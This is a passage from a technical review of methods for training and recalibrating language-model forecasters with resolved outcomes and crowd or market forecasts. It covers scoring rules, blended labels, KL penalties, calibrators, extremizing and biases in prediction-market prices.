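| Base GPT-4 and fine-tuned GPT-4 (full system) | 0.179 |
| Base GPT-4 and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 0.181 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4 only | 0.182 |
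| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only | 0.183 |
| Base GPT-4 only | 0.186 |
| Base GPT-4 only, without news | 0.206 |
| Crowd | 0.149 |

Fine-tuning improved the score by 0.007, about a fifth of the gap between the model without fine-tuning and the crowd. Giving the model news articles improved the score by 0.020. The standard errors are 0.002 to 0.003, so the gain from fine-tuning is probably real but not precisely measured.

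The comparison can't show how much of that gain came from the filter, because the authors did not fine-tune the same model on candidates chosen without regard to the outcome. The crowd forecast makes up half of every target, so the model may have improved by imitating the crowd. It may also have learned from the newer GPT-4 and Claude, whose arguments it was copying. The results for GPT-3.5 fit that explanation. Without news or fine-tuning, its 1106 version scored worse than always answering 50%, yet a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 with news did slightly better than the base GPT-4. Some of the full system's advantage also came from combining two models, since the fine-tuned GPT-4 scored 0.182 by itself.

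Some candidates may have beaten the crowd because the model had memorised the answer. The training questions all resolved before June 2023, and the newer GPT-4 had a knowledge cutoff of April 2023. When Halawi and colleagues asked it directly for the results of past questions, it answered 39% of the politics questions correctly. Selecting candidates that beat the crowd will favour such recall over good reasoning, although the 0.15 limit removes the most confident candidates.

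### Is a reward for beating the crowd any different?

Reinforcement learning can use the margin over the crowd as a reward. With the Brier score, the margin is the crowd's score minus the model's, or (c − y)² − (q − y)², where q is the model's forecast and y is the outcome. If the true probability is p, the expected margin is

(c − p)² − (q − p)².

The model can change only the second term, which is zero when q equals p. The crowd's score is a constant for each question, so subtracting it doesn't change the best forecast.

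The margin avoids the filter's bias because it counts losses as well as wins. When the crowd forecast and the true probability are both 70%, a forecast of 90% gains 0.08 if the event happens and loses 0.32 if it doesn't. Its average margin is −0.04, so training discourages it. The filter would keep the same forecast whenever the event happened. A reward of 1 for beating the crowd and 0 for failing to would have a similar flaw. Forecasts of 71% and 99% would each beat the crowd 70% of the time, so they would earn the same average reward even though 71% is more accurate.

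In group relative policy optimisation, switching from the Brier score to the margin has no effect on training, because the crowd's score is the same in every reward in the group and cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group average. Ye and colleagues proved that this subtraction preserves the average direction in which a proper score pushes the model's forecasts. A crowd baseline is more useful when the model gives only one answer per question. For example, an accurate forecast of 70% has a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, but its margin over a crowd that also gave 70% is zero either way.

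Recent papers use a model's margin over the crowd mainly for evaluation. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), for example, hides the market's probabilities from the model and subtracts the market's log score from the model's. On a fixed set of questions, this difference ranks models in the same order as their ordinary log scores, but it also shows directly whether any of them beat the market.

Training a model on all its forecasts with a proper scoring rule has worked well without crowd forecasts. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 resolved questions. Rewarding the model with the Brier score improved its Brier score on 965 other questions from 0.186 to 0.165 and reduced its calibration error from 11.0 to 5.7 percentage points. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that a model rewarded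 only for correct answers gave probabilities that scored worse than a trivial baseline. Its developers added the Brier score to the reward for open-ended questions and used it alone for yes-or-no questions.

### What has replaced the filter?

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained models on their own better forecasts without using the crowd's. They collected two different forecasts for each of 9,427 resolved Polymarket questions, then used direct preference optimisation to train each model to favour whichever of the two was closer to the outcome. On 2,300 later questions, the Brier score of one 14-billion-parameter model improved from 0.221 to 0.200 and that of another from 0.212 to 0.197. Control versions, trained with randomly assigned preferences, scored 0.214 and 0.212 respectively. Most of the improvement therefore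 came from the outcomes, which the 2024 ablations could not show.

Ranking forecasts this way can still favour overconfidence. Turtel and colleagues argue that the squared error in the Brier score discourages it, but squaring doesn't change which of two forecasts is closer to the outcome. If the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 90% ranks above a forecast of 70% seven times out of ten. The models' forecasts became more extreme after training. The second model came within about 22 points of the outcome on 33% of questions, up from 23%, but missed by more than about 71 points on 8.5%, up from 7.5%. The average score still improved, probably because the model had been underconfident before training.

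Filtering by outcome is safer when events are more predictable, because a wrong forecast is then more likely to reflect poor reasoning than bad luck. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) used historical tasks judged predictable from the evidence available at the time. An 8-billion-parameter model learned from the forecasts of a teacher model that couldn't see the outcomes. Training on all the teacher's forecasts raised the model's score from 22.9 to 34.1 (higher is better), and training on only the correct ones raised it to 39.6.

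Developers can also use the crowd forecast to select which questions to train on, rather than which of the model's forecasts. Afifi and colleagues kept only questions with a market price between 10% and 90% on the forecast date, to exclude those the crowd considered settled. This filter doesn't favour lucky forecasts, because the price was set before anyone knew the outcome.

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for the quality of its searches, evidence and reasoning, as graded by another language model that didn't see the outcome. They left outcomes out of the reward because, in 150 attempts by leading models to forecast 30 live Polymarket questions, attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. Training a 35-billion-parameter model on these grades with one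 reinforcement learning algorithm improved its Brier score from 0.162 to 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions. A second algorithm improved it only to 0.160, and both results were worse than the market's 0.134.

Thirty questions are too few to show that outcomes can't distinguish good reasoning from bad. The randomised controls in the 2025 experiment suggest that thousands of outcomes are enough to do so. Grades avoid the luck in any single outcome, but they can contain systematic errors, as crowd forecasts do.

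## How can one training objective use both outcomes and crowd forecasts?

Halawi and colleagues used the outcome only to choose which forecasts to train on. A developer can instead include both the outcome and the crowd forecast in the loss, the number that training minimizes. The developer can average the two into one label, or score the model against the outcome and add a penalty for moving away from the crowd forecast. These methods amount to the same thing, and both leave the model with part of the crowd's systematic error unless the weight on the crowd forecast shrinks as outcomes accumulate.

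### Daily crowd forecasts in Autocast

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduces Autocast, a collection of 6,707 questions from Metaculus and two other forecasting sites. The dataset includes the crowd forecast for each day a question was open and a news archive sorted by date.

The researchers compared two models that could read this news. One read the ten most relevant articles from the period when the question was open and was trained only on the outcome. The other made a forecast every day after reading one article, which the first model had already converted into a list of numbers. Its target was the average of that day's crowd forecast and the outcome. For a crowd forecast of 70%, the target was 85% if the event later happened and 35% if it didn't. The researchers reasoned that the model would learn from movements in the crowd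 forecast how to respond to new evidence, which it can't learn from the final outcome.

The crowd labels made little difference to accuracy. On a combined score for several question types, where higher is better, the daily model, which was trained with crowd labels, averaged 37.8 across three sizes, and the outcome-only model averaged 37.2. The largest outcome-only model had the best single score. On yes-or-no questions, the largest versions of the two models picked the right answer 63% and 65% of the time, while the crowd's final forecast was right 92% of the time.

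Accuracy is a poor test of this design, though, because the average of a crowd forecast and an outcome always lies on the outcome's side of 50%. The crowd's half of the label therefore mostly affects how confident the model should be. Calibration did differ, with an error of 40% for the largest outcome-only model, 17% for the daily model and 8% for the crowd. Some of the daily model's improvement may have come from its extra network and its different selection of news.

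Almost half of Autocast's questions had not yet resolved. Zou and colleagues pointed out that a model could still train on these questions with the crowd forecast alone as the target. A loss with separate terms for the outcome and the crowd forecast can omit the term for whichever is missing, while averaging them into one target requires both.

### What does a penalty for leaving the crowd teach?

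Lee and colleagues propose a loss that keeps the reward based on outcomes and adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's forecast and the market's. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical.

Suppose the first term is the log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed so that lower is better, and the second is c times the divergence from the crowd forecast m. If the true probability is p and the model answers q, the expected loss is

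−(p + cm) ln q − (1 + c − p − cm) ln(1 − q),

plus a constant that doesn't depend on q. The slope of this expression is zero when (p + cm)/q equals (1 + c − p − cm)/(1 − q), so the best answer is

q = (p + cm)/(1 + c).

With p = 0.6, m = 0.7 and c = 1, the model learns to answer 65%. The same formula holds if the loss uses squared errors, (q − y)² + c(q − m)² for an outcome y, or if the model trains on a single blended label, (y + cm)/(1 + c). Autocast's equal average corresponds to c = 1.

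The formula also shows how much of the crowd's error survives. Subtracting p from both sides gives

q − p = c(m − p)/(1 + c),

so with c = 1 the model keeps half of the error. More data will not remove it, because each new question adds to both terms equally. A model that answers 65% has an expected Brier score 0.0025 worse than one that answers the true 60%, whereas answering the crowd's 70% costs 0.01. A reward for the margin over the crowd, by contrast, leaves the best answer at p.

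### How large should the penalty be?

The best value of c follows from the earlier comparison of the two labels on N similar questions, where b was the crowd's systematic error and s the standard deviation of its random error. If the errors in the two labels are independent, the best weight is the squared error of the average outcome divided by that of the average crowd forecast:

c = p(1 − p)/(Nb² + s²).

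With p = 0.6 and b = s = 0.1, this gives c = 12 for one question, 1 for 23 questions, 0.24 for 100 and 0.02 for 1,000. The crowd's total weight, cN, levels off at 24, so all the crowd forecasts together should never count for more than about 24 outcomes in this example. If c is fixed, the total weight grows with every question added and eventually exceeds this limit.

A language model trains on common and rare kinds of question at the same time, so any single c is a compromise. Developers also don't know b in advance. They can try several values of c and keep the one that scores best on resolved questions held back from training.

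Lee and colleagues suggest a smaller penalty for markets with few participants, whose prices are noisier. According to the formula, this matters most for rare questions. If the random error s rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the best c for a single question falls from 12 to 2.4, but the best c for 100 similar questions only falls from 0.24 to 0.22, because random errors average out. Systematic error matters more when there are many similar questions. Raising b from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the best c for 100 questions from 0.24 to 0.06. A developer with plenty of outcomes therefore needs to know whether markets with few participants are biased in a particular direction, which can't be inferred from the number of participants.

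### A blended label for company takeovers

*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* gives the crowd forecast a 30% share of the label at first, equivalent to c = 0.43, and reduces that share as a deal nears its end. The task is to predict whether an announced takeover will go through, and the crowd forecast comes from the target company's share price. If the buyer offers $50 a share and the shares would fall to $30 without the deal, a price of $46 is four fifths of the way from $30 to $50, which implies an 80% chance of a good result for shareholders. The label uses the price from seven days after the forecast date to give traders time to react to the news.

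Training on the blended label instead of outcomes alone lowered the model's class-balanced Brier score on 404 later deals from 0.181 to 0.151. This score gives the failed deals, about one in seven, the same total weight as all the others, so it isn't comparable with an ordinary Brier score. The gain came from calibration, where the error fell from 0.081 to 0.039, but the model became slightly worse at separating risky deals from safe ones.

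The training method probably explains this. GPT-4o learned through supervised fine-tuning to write a report and a probability. Such a model imitates its targets instead of averaging them, so it may well write 0% or 100% if those are the only targets it has seen. If the market probability is 80% at announcement, blending changes the target to 94% for a deal that succeeds and 24% for one that fails, so even a model that picks one of the two is less extreme.

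The model also beat the market's implied probability, which scored 0.199 after recalibration. That makes it an exception among the designs that train on both outcomes and crowd forecasts. It worked in a specialised field, where it could read thousands of words of research on each deal.

### What if the crowd forecast is an input?

Lee and colleagues also mention the simpler option of giving the model the crowd forecast as input and training it on outcomes alone. If events that the crowd puts at 70% happen 60% of the time, the model can learn to answer 60% when the crowd forecast is 70%. This objective has no penalty for departing from the crowd, so training on enough outcomes could in principle remove the whole error. The developer can also add the number of participants to the input, so that the model can learn how much weight to give thin markets.

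It still takes many outcomes to learn such a correction. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) trained models on 84 resolved markets, each observed at three points while it was open. The inputs included the latest price, trading volume, volatility and time remaining. On 18 later markets, no model beat the latest price on log loss or on Brier score, where the price scored 0.162. The test was very small, and the 95% interval for the price's Brier score ran from 0.099 to 0.231. But 84 outcomes are also very few for learning where market prices are wrong.

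In the takeover study, a decision-tree method called XGBoost did better with this approach. It received the market's probability and 26 other facts about each deal, and scored 0.186 against 0.199 for the recalibrated market. But its forecasts correlated with the market's at 0.75, compared with 0.36 for the language model's, and it did poorly on deals that surprised traders. A model that is given the price can earn most of its reward by copying it, which leaves little incentive to find evidence that the crowd has missed.

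A crowd forecast used as an input must also be available whenever someone uses the model, and most questions don't have one. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives a language model the crowd forecast as a starting estimate where one exists, and finds that this is the most powerful single input for market questions. For questions without a market, it uses the past frequency of similar events instead. If the crowd forecast is used as a label, the model needs it only during training.

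### The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, use the crowd only as a label. They train on both the crowd's probability and how much the forecasters disagreed. Their Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator is a small model that corrects the forecasts of a larger one.

The larger model, such as Claude Sonnet 4, first takes the question and outputs a probability. The calibrator, a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, then takes the question and that probability. It outputs a distribution over the event's probability rather than text. For example, the distribution might put most of its weight between 50% and 70%. Its mean is the corrected forecast, and its width measures the calibrator's uncertainty about that forecast.

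Each distribution is a blend of five Beta distributions. A Beta distribution is a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and it gets narrower as α + β increases. Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are 20 and 7 percentage points.

Training on outcomes can't distinguish between these two curves. The overall chance of a Yes is the mean of the curve, which is 0.6 for both, so both have a log loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51 if the event happens and −ln 0.4 = 0.92 if it doesn't. Two outcomes that shared the same hidden probability would help, since the chance that both are Yes is 40% under the wide curve and 36.5% under the narrow one, but each event happens only once.

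The crowd supplies the missing information. For each Metaculus question, Dai and colleagues sort the individual forecasts into a histogram with 100 bins. Polymarket publishes prices, not individual forecasts, so for its questions they use a histogram of the market's prices between opening and closing, which measures how much the price moved instead of how much people disagreed. The loss is an equally weighted sum of the log loss on the outcome and the divergence between the crowd's histogram and the calibrator's distribution.

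An experiment with 30,000 artificial questions shows how adding human forecasts to the training affects the width of the predicted distribution. For questions whose true distribution was Beta(50, 10), with a standard deviation of 5 points, a small network trained only on outcomes produced Beta(1.4, 0.4), with a standard deviation of 25 points. When simulated human forecasts were added, the network produced Beta(44.8, 9.1), which has almost exactly the right width, and the Brier score improved from 0.194 to 0.183. The simulated forecasts were random draws from the true distribution, so the experiment shows what joint training can do when the crowd has no systematic error.

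On real questions, wider distributions were associated with larger forecasting errors. The confidence the larger models stated in words was a much less reliable guide to error.

### How much did the crowd labels help?

Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. They repeated this for seven larger models. The table gives Brier scores on the test questions, with the standard deviation across the five best training runs in brackets. Isotonic recalibration, included for comparison, is a standard method that adjusts the stated probabilities without using the question text.

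| Model that made the first forecast | First forecast | Isotonic recalibration | Calibrator, outcomes only | Calibrator, outcomes and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.128 (0.001) | 0.125 (0.002) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.138 | 0.138 (0.003) | 0.135 (0.002) |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.135 (0.005) | 0.133 (0.002) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.185 | 0.141 | 0.138 (0.001) | 0.137 (0.004) |
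| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.174 | 0.138 | 0.135 (0.003) | 0.133 (0.003) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.170 | 0.140 | 0.138 (0.004) | 0.135 (0.002) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.138 (0.002) | 0.136 (0.003) |

The crowd labels improved the score for all seven models, but only by 0.001 to 0.003, which is about the size of the spread between runs. The consistency suggests a real effect, although all seven comparisons use the same test questions, so chance could have moved them in the same direction. The calibrator also became slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones for all seven. Calibration error fell for four models and rose for three.

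Most of the improvement over the first forecasts came from simple recalibration. With Claude Sonnet 4, the isotonic method accounted for 0.017 of the 0.021 gain. One reason is that 83% of the test questions resolved No, so answering 17% to every question would have scored 0.141. Several of the first forecasts scored worse than that, and a calibrator that saw the question without a first forecast scored 0.140.

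The human crowd scored 0.061 on the same questions. The best calibrator scored 0.125, only a fifth of the way from the constant forecast's score to the crowd's. This design therefore improves the model but doesn't come close to beating the crowd. The larger models answered from memory, without any news, while the crowd could read the news and its histograms include forecasts made after the question opened. The test set also favoured busy markets. A Polymarket question needed at least 100 recorded prices to enter the test set but only five to enter the training set, where the crowd did worse, scoring 0.085.

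The calibrator did beat two models fine-tuned for forecasting. Applied to the ordinary Qwen3 32B, it scored 0.133, compared with 0.137 for the Future-as-Label model, which was fine-tuned from Qwen3 32B. The gap was larger at 8 billion parameters, 0.137 to 0.157, but isotonic recalibration alone improved the fine-tuned model's score to 0.139. Xu and colleagues argue that a fair comparison between fine-tuning and an external calibrator would give both the same data and amount of computation. Here the calibrator had the advantage of training on data from the two platforms that supplied the test questions, whereas the Future-as-Label model had trained on questions generated from news articles.

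### Did the outcomes correct the crowd?

Dai and colleagues also varied the weights of the two terms. With forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4, the calibrator scored 0.127 when trained on outcomes alone, 0.125 when trained on the crowd alone, and between 0.125 and 0.127 when trained on both, with the crowd weighted from a tenth to ten times as much as the outcome. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were similar, at 0.138 for outcomes alone, 0.137 for the crowd alone and 0.135 to 0.137 for the mixtures. Adding outcomes to the crowd labels therefore barely changed the score for either model.

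Equal weights don't give the two labels equal influence, which may be part of the explanation. Moving the mean of a Beta distribution a small distance δ away from the true probability p raises the log loss by about δ²/(2p(1 − p)). Moving it the same distance from the centre of the crowd's histogram raises the divergence by about δ²/(2σ²), where σ is the histogram's standard deviation. The second increase is p(1 − p)/σ² times the first, and this ratio corresponds to c in the earlier formula. If p is about 0.7, the ratio is about 21 when σ is 10 percentage points and about 5 when σ is 20. A crowd whose members largely agree therefore influences the forecast much more than the outcome does, whether or not the crowd is right.

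Tests with altered labels support this reading. When the researchers added ten percentage points to every human forecast in the training data, the calibrator's Brier score with Claude Sonnet 4 worsened from 0.126 to 0.137, and its calibration error rose from 0.036 to 0.109. If the calibrator had adopted half of the shift, as it should with c = 1, the Brier score would have worsened by only about 0.0025. It worsened by 0.011, which is close to what adopting the full shift would cause. With Llama 3.3 70B, the score worsened by 0.012.

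Other kinds of damage had different effects:

| Human forecasts used in training | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcomes only) | 0.127 | 0.138 |
| Unchanged | 0.126 | 0.136 |
| Only 10% of them kept | 0.129 | 0.137 |
| 25% replaced with random numbers | 0.131 | 0.144 |
| 50% replaced with random numbers | 0.144 | 0.155 |
| Moved halfway towards 50% | 0.157 | 0.170 |
| Made 1.5 times as far from 50% | 0.125 | 0.134 |
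| Lowered by ten points | 0.125 | 0.134 |

Keeping only a tenth of the human forecasts did little harm, although for Claude Sonnet 4 it removed the small advantage over using outcomes alone. The slight improvements in the last two rows probably arose because a large share of questions resolved No and both changes push most forecasts towards zero.

Moving the human forecasts halfway to 50% worsened the results most. The calibrated forecasts then scored worse than the larger models' original forecasts, 0.157 against 0.146 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.170 against 0.157 for Llama 3.3 70B, even though every training question still had its correct outcome. Real crowds are rarely that underconfident, and the same outcomes would have been enough to detect the error and correct the crowd forecasts before training.

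## Where do crowds err, and can the errors be learned?

The simplest way to improve a crowd forecast is to recalibrate it on resolved questions, which doesn't require a language model. Training a language model is worthwhile only if the model beats this correction. Crowds make systematic errors, but most are small or vary with the topic and the time left before the question resolves, so learning them takes many outcomes.

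### Why is an average of forecasts too cautious?

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. The odds start at 1 to 1. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so a forecaster who sees one flip land heads should put the odds at 2 to 1, or 67%. If both forecasters saw the same flip, 67% is still the best estimate. But if they saw separate flips and both landed heads, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%, while the average of their forecasts is still 67%.

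Extremizing corrects this by moving an average forecast p away from 50%:

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

The formula raises the odds to the power a. With a = 2, a forecast of 67% becomes 80% and one of 70% becomes 84%. With a = 1.5, 70% becomes 78%. If a is below 1, forecasts move towards 50%.

The right value of a depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), forecasts from a team that works closely together need little extremizing, while forecasts from very different sources need a lot. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes a similar argument from Baron and colleagues (2014). If every forecaster says 60% but each has different information, someone who knew all of it could be much more confident.

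Average forecasts are also too close to 50% because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If a forecaster's best estimate is 97%, random error can raise the forecast by at most 3 points but can lower it by much more, so errors move the average towards 50%.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a formula for combining forecasts that has one adjustable number. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, it beat several widely used methods. But 69 outcomes can't determine the adjustable number precisely, however many experts forecast each one, and a value chosen in hindsight may not suit new questions.

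Jaime Sevilla's *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021) reports a larger test on 899 resolved Metaculus questions. Averaging the forecasters' log odds, with more weight on recent forecasts, gave a Brier score of 0.116. Extremizing that average with a = 1.55, the value that best fitted these questions, improved the score to 0.111. A value taken from theory, which approaches 1.73 for large crowds, did equally well, so the gain doesn't come from overfitting. However, the extremized average did no better than Metaculus's own published forecast, which a developer would have started from. That forecast also scored 0.111 on the 774 questions that had one.

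The formula also assumes that the forecasters started from even odds. Lichtendahl and colleagues give the example of rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. If two forecasters with independent evidence both say 30%, each has found evidence in favour of rain, and the combined evidence supports a 62% chance. The formula with a = 2 would instead lower the forecast to 16%, because 30% is below 50%. It is therefore better to move forecasts away from the base rate than away from 50%. Sevilla did this with a base rate of 36%, the share of questions that had resolved Yes, and the score improved to 0.106. However, that base rate came from the test questions.

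Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that when forecasters share enough information, the best combined forecast can be closer to the base rate than the average forecast. People on a public platform often read the same news and each other's forecasts, so a value of *a* that works for isolated experts may be too large for the platform's users.

### Platt scaling and isotonic recalibration

Platt scaling, also known as logistic recalibration, adds a second number to the extremizing formula. It works on log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

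new log odds = k + a × old log odds.

With k = 0, this is the same as extremizing. A negative k lowers every forecast, which helps if the crowd tends to overestimate the chance of Yes. For example, with k = −0.5 and a = 1, 70% becomes 59% and 30% becomes 21%. The developer chooses the k and a that give the best log score on resolved questions.

Isotonic recalibration replaces each forecast with the observed frequency of Yes among similar forecasts, without assuming a formula. A higher forecast can never get a lower replacement. Suppose a developer has 100 resolved questions at each of 60%, 70% and 80%, and the Yes rates are 55%, 74% and 70%. The last two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both groups 72%. This can fit a crowd whose errors differ between low, middle and high forecasts, but it overfits more easily. If the 20 lowest forecasts all resolved No, the method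 gives 0% to new questions in that range, and the log score is infinitely bad if one of them resolves Yes.

With thousands of outcomes, the choice between Platt scaling and isotonic recalibration may hardly matter. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) recalibrated existing forecasts for 4,974 questions, most of them from Polymarket, Manifold and other crowd platforms. They fitted each correction only on outcomes already known at the forecast date. The Brier score was 0.0757 with Platt scaling and 0.0756 with isotonic recalibration.

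### What do market prices get wrong?

Traders can see a market price and bet against it, so the price is not a simple average, and how much it errs has to be measured. The best-known error is the favourite–longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes ("longshots") cost too much and likely ones ("favourites") cost too little.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for this bias in 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. If held until the market resolved, shares bought for less than 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent on them, while shares bought for 90 cents or more gained 0.83%. But the average price of the cheaper shares was about 1.2 cents, which was only 0.23 cents too high. Removing an error of 0.23 percentage points would improve the Brier score by about 0.000005.

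The loss of 19.3% has a 95% interval from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%. The result also depends on how the researchers weighted the trades. Longshots lost 6.3% when every market had equal weight but gained 4.1% when every event did. The two weightings differ because one event can contain dozens of markets. A training set usually counts each market once, and by that measure cheap shares paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. Their average return was still negative because losses in the cheapest markets are large relative to the price. A developer who lowered every forecast that was already below 10% to correct for longshot bias would, on average, have made those forecasts slightly worse.

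Errors in the middle of the price range can be much larger. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) fitted Platt scaling to trades up to the end of 2025 on Polymarket and Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. The table shows how Le's values of *a* for Kalshi would change a price of 70%, leaving out the offset *k*.

| Topic | Under 1 hour left | 1–2 days left | Over a month left |
|---|---|---|---|
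| Politics | 76% | 78% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 81% |
| Crypto | 70% | 74% | 76% |
| Finance | 69% | 67% | 73% |
| Weather | 64% | 69% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 67% | 69% |

Prices more than a month before a market ends tend to be too close to 50%. In politics this is true at almost every horizon, while short-term weather prices are too extreme. Le reached the same conclusion using isotonic recalibration, which turned a price of 75% into 89% in politics and 69% in weather.

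Political markets on Kalshi thus seem to offer the most to learn. Miscalibration accounted for 0.024 of their Brier score of 0.119, compared with 0.001 or less for every other topic. But these figures give more weight to heavily traded contracts, and the data include only one American presidential election. Prices of Electoral College contracts, which depend on that election, were among the most compressed towards 50%. Political prices on Polymarket had a similar bias (an average a of 1.45), but many concerned the same election, so they are only partly independent evidence.

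### Where the studies disagree

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe agree with Le about politics. They found that longshots lost money and favourites gained, however the trades were weighted. The evidence on sports is less clear. Le found the usual bias more than a month before the event and little bias closer to it. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, who combined all horizons, found that sports favourites lost 0.23% when every market had equal weight. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites earlier evidence of a reverse bias in baseball and ice hockey betting. It also reports that calibration in sports markets doesn't change steadily as the markets near their end, so a study that combines all horizons can miss errors that cancel out.

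For weather, *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) supports Le's finding that short-term prices are too extreme. In markets on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities, outcomes priced between 75 and 95 cents six hours before the day's peak happened about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, however, found small gains on weather shares that cost 90 cents or more. Both results can be right because the price ranges and times differ, but applying one study's correction to the other's prices would make them less accurate.

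Correcting even a large, persistent bias may do little for the average score. Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible curve to 1,585 events from December to May and tested it on 310 events in July. The log loss fell from 1.4450 to 1.4445, and none of their three scores improved significantly. The bias was still there in July. Betting against short-term favourites that month would have returned 51% after fees, with a 95% interval from 2% to 103%, ignoring the gap between buying and selling prices. The average score barely changed because few prices were in the affected range.

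### Thin markets and slow updating

In a market with few traders, a price may be out of date. In an extreme case reported by Le, Kalshi contracts about the Biden administration had an a of −0.14 in the last one to three hours before closing, which means that higher prices went with slightly fewer Yes outcomes. Le attributes this to thin, stale markets during the change of administration. Tiwari and colleagues found that corrections based on language models' forecasts were about seven times larger in the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants than in the quarter with the most.

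More money doesn't always make prices better calibrated, though. In Kalshi's political markets, a was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract, so the large trades took place at more compressed prices. The evidence for the same pattern on Polymarket is weak.

Forecasting platforms have a similar problem when people don't return to update their forecasts. In Sevilla's test on Metaculus questions, giving recent forecasts more weight improved the median's Brier score from 0.134 to 0.121, more than twice the gain from extremizing. Metaculus already weights its crowd forecast this way, so a developer who starts from the published number already has most of the benefit.

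A developer can check for any remaining slowness in the crowd's updates without waiting for outcomes. If the crowd has fully taken in the news, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next change in its forecast. If increases tend to follow increases, the crowd is lagging, and moving its forecast a little further in the direction of the latest change should improve it.

### Why can't a single curve reorder questions?

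Platt scaling with a positive a keeps all forecasts in their original order. Isotonic recalibration can create ties but can't put a lower forecast above a higher one. If a political market stands at 70% and a weather market at 72%, both with less than an hour left, a single curve of either kind will leave the weather event at least as likely as the political one. Le's separate values of a change the forecasts to 76% for the political event and 66% for the weather event, reversing the order.

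A single recalibration curve can therefore improve calibration, but it can't make a crowd better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. It also can't correct opposite errors on different topics that cancel out overall. Removing those requires a separate correction for each topic.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, uses the same a for every source of questions but a different k for each. A single curve for all sources had moved well-founded extreme forecasts too far towards the middle when they came from sources where Yes was unusually rare or common. Using separate values of k worked better in every comparison. However, the forecasts were a language model's rather than a crowd's, and recalibration made little difference to the complete system, which could search for evidence. Learned calibrators that read the question,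 such as the one by Dai and colleagues, can make even finer distinctions.

### How many outcomes does it take to detect an error?

Suppose a developer suspects that events the crowd puts at 70% actually happen 65% or 75% of the time. Among N independent questions, the observed Yes rate has a standard error of about √(0.7 × 0.3/N). For a 5-point error to equal two standard errors,

N = 0.21/0.025² = 336,

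or about 340 resolved questions. Even then the developer has only an even chance of detecting it, because luck makes the observed error smaller than 5 points about half of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 660 questions. The number grows with the inverse square of the error, so by the two-standard-error rule a 10-point error takes 84 questions, a 2-point error 2,100 and a 1-point error 8,400.

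These questions have to be independent, but market data contain far fewer independent outcomes than trades. When Le grouped trades by event, the standard errors became about 50 times larger, so about 2,500 trades carry only as much information as one independent trade. Kalshi's 4.9 million political trades came from about 850 events, enough for two groups of 340.

Le divided the Kalshi data into 216 groups by six topics, nine horizons and four trade sizes. At 340 independent questions per group, a developer would need over 73,000 questions, even if every price were near 70%. After allowing for the links between trades, Le found that about half of the variation in *a* between groups was noise, so a developer who applied all 216 values unchanged would partly be correcting errors that don't exist. The patterns also don't carry over well to new topics. Le's model predicted poorly when it had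 to estimate values for a topic it had not included.

A correction can still be worthwhile before the error is statistically clear. Removing a true 5-point error improves the Brier score by 0.0025, while the uncertainty in a correction estimated from N questions worsens it by 0.21/N on average. These effects cancel out at N = 84. With only 40 questions, applying the full estimated correction worsens the Brier score by about 0.003 on average.

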